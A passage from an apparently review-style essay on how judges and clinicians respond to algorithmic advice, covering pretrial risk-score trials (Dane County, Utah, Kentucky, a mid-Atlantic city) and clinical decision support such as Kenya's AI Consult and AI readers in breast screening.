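Tests of the last three may exist elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research on how judges respond to AI advice. Medical experiments on confidence displays are a poor substitute for that research, because judges can rarely order anything like another scan and must also weigh matters, such as punishment, that no risk estimate covers.

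At a hearing after Loomis's sentencing, defense expert David Thompson testified that courts did not know which population COMPAS compared a defendant with, and that using it for sentencing risked greatly overestimating the danger a defendant posed. The judge left the sentence in place. That decision is weak evidence of how judges respond to such testimony, because the judge had already sentenced Loomis and heard no competing estimate of his risk.

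A useful experiment would give judges the same cases with one score, two scores that agree or two that conflict, and ask for both a decision and an estimate. As with the panels of AI advisers, one group should see only the average of the two scores. Because of the selective labels problem, the results might not apply to people whom judges normally detain. The experiment would have to be large to detect an effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and changing how a tool presents uncertainty would probably have a smaller effect.

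## What happened when courts used risk scores

Court records show what judges decide in real cases, but not what would have happened if they had decided differently. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky judge who, in August 2018, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. If the judge had released him without bail and he had missed court, the record would show a mistake. Because he was jailed, no record can show whether he would have come back.

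### Working around the missing outcomes

White's case is an example of the selective labels problem, which makes it hard to tell how well a court's judges recognize risk. Suppose judges detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 20% of the 700 they release miss court. If released, far more than 20% of the other 300 would have missed court if the judges are good at recognizing risk, but only about 20% if they detain people at random. The court's records would be the same in both cases because detained defendants have no chance to miss court.

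One solution is to show judges the risk score in a random half of cases. Suppose this produces the following results for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and came to court | 560 | 575 |
| Released and missed court | 140 | 145 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

The total number of errors in each group is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the detained people would have come to court. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so the number who would come to court if released should be about the same in both. The judges who saw the score released 15 more people who came to court, so they must have detained 15 fewer people needlessly. They also released five more people who missed court, so on balance they made 10 fewer errors.

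Another solution uses courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release some people of the kind that the strict judges detain. How those people behave after release helps researchers estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which risk scores were provided at random. At a defendant's first hearing there, a court commissioner acting as judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the full trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) notes that a single judge took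 part and saw the PSA report only in even-numbered cases.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24.5% when the judge had. In about 70% of these disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. The judge required cash bail about equally often with the PSA (25.6%) and without it (25.2%), so the recommendations affected which defendants had to post bail more than they affected the number who did.

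The judge's decisions did not become more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Seeing the PSA made no significant difference to either, whether misbehavior meant missing court, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. The results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. The judge also did not get better at choosing which cash bail recommendations to override.

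The tool never decided alone in the trial, but the records still limit how well it could have done. In the group without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. If three-quarters of them avoided a new arrest, following the tool would have imposed cash bail needlessly on about 146 people. The judge required cash bail from 89 people for whom the tool recommended release. Even if all 89 would have avoided a new arrest, the judge imposed needless cash bail on fewer people than the tool would have.

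Using this kind of reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, whichever outcome they used. For violent arrests, the tool's total error rate was also clearly higher. The tool and the judge did not clearly differ in how often they released people who misbehaved. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge, although that result is weak evidence about newer models.

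The result for violent arrests reflects how often the tool recommended cash bail and has little to do with how well the PSA predicts violence. Only about 5% of people in the data had a new violent arrest. If 5% would have had one on a signature bond, a judge who requires cash bail from 25% of people can be wrong about at most 30%. The tool recommended it for 36%, so it must be wrong about at least 31% and would make more errors than the judge even if it ranked everyone perfectly. The 36% came from the county's matrix for turning scores into recommendations, and a different matrix could have done better with the same scores.

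Like the smaller sample, the full trial showed no sign that the PSA improved outcomes. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA changed decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds with the PSA and 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Yet 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were arrested again, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

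Danser and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail may also have done little to change defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a judge with perfect predictions could rarely prevent misbehavior by requiring cash bail.

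Raji and Liu suggest that the design may have understated the PSA's effect. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently, or may learn its patterns and apply them when it is hidden. Either habit would make the two groups of cases look more alike. Raji and Liu rely on models and simulations, which give reason for caution but do not show how the Dane County judge behaved. In January 2020, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). Comparing decisions made before and after the change might have settled the question, but the pandemic disrupted the courts two months later.

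### Utah's harsher judges

A second trial of the PSA found the opposite kind of disagreement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made the first decision alone at a computer, using the charges, the police officer's written account and any criminal history they looked up. For half of the defendants, the file also contained the PSA.

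In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, judges demanded cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. In cases decided with the PSA, the share was 46.1%. Judges released people against a recommendation of cash bail in 5% to 6% of cases in either group. They released about 18% of people without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and about 24% when they did.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how much weight is given to each kind of harm. Imai and colleagues tried many combinations of weights for cash bail, for a new crime, and for demanding bail from someone who would have behaved anyway. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. These results are more useful than a single accuracy figure because people who disagree about the value of liberty can each look up the result for their own view. The analysis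 assumes that the researchers saw everything that influenced the judges, which is plausible here because there was no hearing and the researchers obtained the files.

Imai and colleagues also argue that risk scores measure the wrong thing. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but a judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Two people with the same high score may need different decisions if bail would stop one from offending and have no effect on the other. A tool could show two estimates side by side, one for release and one for bail. Imai and colleagues do not build such a tool, and Dane County's experience suggests that the two estimates would often be nearly the same.

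### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how judges differ in their ability to override a tool, which neither trial did. It used 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Because the judges worked rotating shifts, the choice of judge was close to random for people arrested at the same time and place.

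The city had developed its own tool, which gave defendants one score from 1 to 6 for their risk of missing court and another for their risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for people who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges released 54% of those people and detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18% of cases.

A lenient judge may override a tool often while agreeing with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, the method works like this:

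1. Find the 83% of all defendants with the lowest risk scores. These are the people the tool would release if it had to release as many as the judge did.
2. Estimate how many of them would miss court or be arrested again if all of them went free. No judge released them all, but some came closer than others. Suppose that judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct from 13% of those they released, and that judges who released 90% saw it from 14%. Extending the line to 100% gives an estimate of 15%.
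3. Compare this with the misconduct rate among the people whom the judge actually released. If it was 17%, the judge's overrides raised misconduct by 2 percentage points.

Many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so the line usually did not have to extend far. The estimate still narrows the answer a great deal. If Angelova and colleagues had not used the random assignment, and had allowed that all or none of the detained people might have misbehaved, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

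An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of its usual rate. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded histories. They seem to have differed in how they used private information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, the better judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better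 judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Most of this information was in the same written report as the score. Judges usually made their decisions from that report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A clearer report could therefore separate facts that have predicted misconduct from those that have not. The study identifies what to put in such a report, but it does not show that judges would use it well.

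Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges with a machine-learning model. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, made better decisions than they did. Such a model can outperform the judges by leaving out the random variation in their decisions, so this result suggests that inconsistency caused a large part of their errors.

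The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so scoring them on prediction is fairer than scoring sentencing judges that way. The results were similar for missed court dates and new arrests considered separately, and for defendants of different races. But a new arrest is not proof of a new crime. Since all 62 judges saw the tool's advice, the study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

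### How the tool could lose in one court and win in another

The results from Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city look contradictory, but the two studies asked different questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool's actual recommendations, while Angelova and colleagues asked how well the tool would do if it released as many people as the judge. A tool can lose the first comparison and win the second. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released:

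| Who decides | People who must pay cash bail | Of these, would have come to court | Released and missed court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 180 | 130 | 310 |
| Tool, with the county's cut-off | 360 | 255 | 95 | 350 |
| Tool, with a cut-off that matches the judge's rate | 250 | 170 | 120 | 290 |

This tool ranks people better than the judge does, but the county's cut-off makes its recommendations worse. A county in this position should change the cut-off before blaming the tool or the judge.

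Other differences probably mattered too. The mid-Atlantic tool was built from local data, and its scores predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model did. The PSA uses the same formula everywhere and apparently distinguished poorly between defendants in Dane County. The judges also differed. If one judge in ten can beat a good tool, the single judge in Dane County may have been one of them. More cases from that judge would not show whether others could too.

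The judges also had different information. The Dane County judge held a hearing with lawyers present, whereas Utah's judges saw only a file and the mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before the hearing. More information can help a judge correct a tool, but it can also distract the judge.

Finally, researchers defined an override differently. In Dane County and Utah, they looked at whether the judge required cash, though some defendants paid it and went home. Angelova and colleagues looked at whether the defendant was released. By their definition, a judge in the city they studied detained a low-risk defendant by setting bail that the defendant turned out to be unable to pay.

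### Kentucky adds a recommendation

In the PSA trials, judges received scores and recommendations together, so the results cannot show which of the two changed decisions. The effects can be separated in Kentucky, where judges already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a new law in June 2011 recommended setting no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for people at high risk. According to McKay, about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk just before the change, but judges had been releasing only 32% of this group without money bail.

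*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared people just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Scores ran from 0 to 24, and high risk began at 14. People who scored 13 and 14 were very similar, but after a new law took effect in June 2011, only those who scored 13 received a recommendation of leniency. If judges then became more lenient toward them but not toward people who scored 14, the law is the likely reason.

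The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some of them may previously have ignored. To separate this effect from that of the recommendation, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The difference in decisions there before and after the law suggested that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line where the recommendation changes. These increases are relative, so if judges had previously set no money bail for 30 of 100 such defendants, they would now do so for 39 to 42.

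Albright also examined people charged only with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for this group, even though the risk level should have added almost nothing, since a judge hardly needs a tool to see that such people are low risk.

Albright attributes the increase in leniency to shared blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake, whereas a judge who detains someone needlessly, as may have happened to Keith White, usually never finds out. If the judge followed an official recommendation, the legislature takes part of the blame for a bad release. This fits the theory that judges may follow a tool because they fear the consequences of departing from it. But the increase is also consistent with judges feeling that they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, whatever the risk to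 themselves.

The effect is much larger than in the laboratory experiments on formats and warnings, where decisions barely changed. It may depend on the recommendation's authority. The same recommendation from a software company would carry less weight than one set by statute, and would give a judge less protection from criticism. Albright also cites a study of American immigration authorities, whose release rate fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

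A recommendation puts pressure on judges as well as informing them. If a court wants judges to weigh uncertain evidence for themselves, it has reason to show the prediction without a recommendation, or at least to keep the two visibly separate. A court may prefer the pressure if it wants fewer people in jail. Albright's figure of 30% to 40% measures how much more lenient judges became, which doesn't by itself show that they released the right people.

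### Virginia and the wider record

The effects of risk scores on judges' decisions may not last. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify low-risk people whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often departed from the tool's advice and that its influence on sentences declined over time. Judges were more lenient than the tool toward some groups, depending on age, marriage and employment, and gave longer sentences to Black defendants.

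Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the decline as reassurance that judges are not falling into automation bias. It counts against the fear that judges will increasingly obey software. But the average can fall while some judges still accept wrong scores without checking them. Judges who have stopped reading the reports will also miss the cases in which the reports are right.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to divert people. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. But the simulation did not correct for the selective labels problem, so if judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the true increase in reoffending would be larger than the simulated one.

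The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe. It found that the use of risk tools was associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If 40% of people were incarcerated without the tools, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 30% were incarcerated with them. If 30% reoffended without the tools, 0.85 would mean that about 27% reoffended with them.

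Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence for these gains as low, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a larger reform, as Kentucky did when it changed its law, so comparing the years before and after can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of the other changes. The Dane County trial avoided this problem and found no reduction in new arrests or days in jail.

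### Whether courts should limit overrides

If most judges make a tool's decisions worse, a court could require them to follow it unless they have a documented reason or a colleague's approval. The best evidence for such a rule comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where overrides did harm on average, even by the legal standard judges were supposed to apply. Unlimited discretion also makes a defendant's freedom depend on which judge is on duty, and poor overrides keep some defendants in jail who would have come to court.

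*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), adds evidence that judges can follow a tool's recommendations more closely without endangering the public. When a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The high-compliance judges released over three times as many defendants as the low-compliance judges, but the defendants assigned to each group reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where compliance was higher. Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge.

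This finding supports releasing more people, but it is weaker evidence for following the tool's recommendations. Anwar and colleagues measured compliance only with recommendations to release, so a judge who released everyone would have counted as fully compliant. The result may show that releasing more people was safe regardless of how they were chosen. To show that the tool selected the right people, researchers would have to compare it with judges who released the same number, as Angelova and colleagues did.

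The first argument against limiting overrides is that some tools are worse than this one. If the Dane County judge had been required to follow the PSA, more people would have faced cash bail with no detectable benefit. Requiring judges to follow a tool also carries every fault in its inputs or matrix into the decision. Jonathan Mercedes's judge could not have corrected for the mistaken pending charge, and New Jersey courts would have had to detain people with the lowest possible scores solely because of the charge. Limiting overrides also moves the human judgment about how much risk to accept from the judge, who has to explain it in court, to the committee that wrote the matrix.

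A limit on overrides would also constrain the judges who improve on the tool. Angelova and colleagues would prefer to constrain only the least skilled judges and teach them what the best ones do, but it is hard to tell which judges are which. Their estimate that 10% of judges beat the tool is for the whole group, and they warn that their figures for individual judges are generally too imprecise to rely on. Experience and political affiliation do not help, because the better and worse judges were similar in both. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a court could hardly restrict a judge's powers on that basis.

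Work by Rambachan, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, suggests limiting judges' discretion over certain decisions instead of limiting certain judges. Rambachan used the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues but made weaker assumptions about what judges want. Letting a model decide was an improvement in the kinds of case where judges made systematic mistakes. When the model decided every case, the result depended on how one valued the different errors.

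A court that wants to limit overrides could reasonably start with decisions to detain people whom the tool rates as low risk. These made up about 10% of all cases in the mid-Atlantic city, and the RAND results suggest that many such detentions do little for public safety. The court could require a second judge to approve them, while leaving judges free to release people against the tool's advice. This would still block some good overrides, because the best judges sometimes have sound reasons to detain a person with a low score, and it would be a mistake where the tool is poor.

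Courts could test the rule before adopting it. To address Raji and Liu's objection to the Dane County trial, they could apply it to a random half of a court's judges rather than a random half of each judge's cases, so that no judge has to switch between two ways of working. The comparison should count jail days as well as new arrests and missed court dates, because a rule that frees more people without increasing arrests or missed dates has succeeded.

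## What happened when clinics used decision support

Clinics have an advantage over courts for studying disagreement because both kinds of mistake can come to light. A tumor that a radiologist dismisses usually keeps growing until a later scan or a symptom reveals it, but that can take years, and many studies end before then.

### Alerts that interrupt

Hospital software often signals a disagreement with a pop-up that the clinician must deal with before continuing. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where such alerts appeared 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is about five seconds per alert, which is rarely enough time to check a chart.

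Clinicians override most of the alerts in many systems. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical center where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily.

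Ignoring alerts can start as a sensible response and become a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who have seen enough false alarms may override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm. Turning the alerts off would also have a drawback, since the same paper cites evidence that decision support can cut medication errors in hospitals by as much as 81%.

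According to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision. A high override rate therefore does not prove that clinicians are tired or careless. Some alerts also appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that appears when physicians open a patient's home medication list before the pharmacist has finished with it, and tells them to verify the medications.

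Clinicians sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision rather than to reject the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243 (60%). In 650 of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. The study's figures do not show how many of them later followed the advice.

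Clinicians sometimes override a smaller share of alerts when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign of growing alert fatigue.

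Most of these overrides involved patients who had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and 4% of the alerts for everyone else. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could safely take it again. Whether or not that reasoning is sound, an alert that mentioned the earlier prescription and explained why the risk remained would address it.

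Finding out how many overrides are mistakes requires reviewing individual cases. The medical center's 92% figure suggests that most overrides are harmless when most alerts are trivial. A review of a more selective tool in Kenya had less reassuring results.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect, while examining an infant with her stethoscope. She credited AI Consult, software that double-checks her work, and said she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri works for Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics. Clinical officers train for three years, plus an internship, and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

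The earliest version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had used it. The advice nearly always matched local guidelines, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of cases. The reviewers judged some of the advice harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of these the clinician's final notes reflected at least part of it. They had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, but the software's advice reduced the risk in only 118 consultations. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

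In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Each time a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and one of three colors:

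- Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda developed much of this design by trial and error. In testing, gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts, so the team relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. The team added the green check mark because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming. It also moved the checks earlier, because they first ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, and by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it.

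Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. For the other half, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of those visits.

| | First month | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval) | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
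| Fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval) | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the difference between the groups is more reliable than the totals.

The improvement after the first month coincided with several changes. Clinicians had often left red alerts unresolved, so Penda appointed experienced colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with other clinicians' rates. It also made the software faster. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it, who could not see the alerts.

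Clinicians can clear a red alert by changing the treatment or by writing a fuller note. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the reviewers judged only the written record, so part of the improvement may have been in documentation. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The colors conveyed useful information, but a green check mark was not a reliable sign that the diagnosis or treatment was correct. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended with yellow and 21% of those that ended with green. For treatment, they found errors in a third of the green cases.

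### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, but only about 40% of patients had answered the follow-up call. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes more thoroughly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis.

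Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI Consult (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

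The quality of documented care improved, with expert reviewers more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate in the AI Consult group (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). This is compatible with the unclear effect on patients, because most primary care patients recover even if their treatment is imperfect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

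The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

The 716 includes decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions to reject it, so the result is not a rate of mistaken overrides. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, clinicians followed at least part of the advice in the other 484 cases, so many of the problems seem to have involved advice they followed only in part. A hospital that records each alert as either "accepted" or "overridden" would miss these problems.

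### Findings that only the software flagged

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and say whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centers hold a further review, called arbitration, only if the two readers disagree. Others also review cases in which both recommend recall. In Germany, the two readers and a program director decide at a consensus conference.

Two recent studies added software to this process without replacing a reader. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), readers in northeast Scotland first reached their usual decision without AI. If the software flagged a woman they had not recalled, people reviewed her images again. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), every woman the software flagged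 was referred to the consensus conference, where the radiologists could see its output for the first time.

| | Scotland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the study | 10,889 | 15,356 |
| Reviewed only because of AI | 1,345 | 861 |
| Recalled after that review | 55 (4%) | 149 (17%) |
| Cancers found as a result | 11 | 10 |

The German figures are the differences between the totals with and without AI. Reviewers rejected 96% of the software's additional flags in Scotland and 83% in Germany. The flags they accepted still increased the number of cancers found by about 10% in both countries. The Scottish software flagged a larger share of women, which may help explain why reviewers recalled a smaller share of those it flagged.

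Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on most of the Scottish reviews (848) and recalled only seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. They most often rejected a flag because the breast looked much the same as in earlier mammograms, a reason they gave in 54% of cases. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration, so in those cases the flag led reviewers to reverse decisions that colleagues had discussed.

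Both studies have a temporary version of the selective labels problem. Neither yet shows how many of the rejected flags were cancers, because women whom the reviewers did not recall will usually have their next mammogram two or three years later.

### When arbitrators overruled correct flags

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women in London, so they already knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with Google's software. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated under each center's usual rules. The arbitrators saw the first reader's opinion, the software's output and the areas it had highlighted, according to Xi and Golden (2026) in *Improving breast cancer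 screening workflows with machine learning*.

The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers also counted cancers found between screenings or at the next screening, some of which may have been impossible to see at the time.

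Before arbitration, the reader and software together had flagged about a third of those later cancers, roughly twice as many as two human readers had. After arbitration, the share fell to between 8% and 9%. The arbitrators rejected the software's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. The original screening caught 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 appeared at the next screening.

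The arbitrators had a good reason to reject many of the flags. Among the 84 women for whom the researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had marked the wrong place in 36. It was right that these women had cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the highlighted area would not have found it. In 24 cases, the software had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer and other areas, which may have made the real finding less convincing.

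Earlier mammograms may also have contributed. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases that went to arbitration with the software. As in Scotland, reviewers may have dismissed a suspicious area because it had not changed. That is usually sensible, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same after three years.

Arbitration removed about 117 cancers from the group to be recalled, but it also spared about 3,900 women without cancer from unnecessary tests. Telling arbitrators to trust the software more could therefore catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary tests. It would be better to improve the software's marks so that arbitrators could more easily distinguish cancers from false alarms.

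Using software as the second reader also moves work from reading to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall and by 142% at the center that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming that arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates 46% fewer screening reads and 60% more arbitration reads.

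### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or reading supported by AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read, so it influenced both how much human attention an examination received and what the radiologists saw.

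*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The full results, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, include cancers that appeared between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the gain did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

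By these percentages, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms by then. Finding them early may still save lives, and the European panel takes it as a good sign that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

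The trial is good evidence for using score-based reading and decision support together. It doesn't show how the software should present a disagreement to radiologists, because every woman in the AI group had both. If the benefit came mainly from having two radiologists read the riskiest 10% or so of examinations, a hospital could keep the scores, hide the decision-support marks, and still get most of the benefit.

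### Collapsed lungs and extra scans

Clinicians can also respond to disagreement by ordering a better test. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* examined this in an online simulation with 231 emergency physicians in Turkey. For each of 20 chest X-rays, the physicians said whether the patient had a collapsed lung, then saw the image with the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan.

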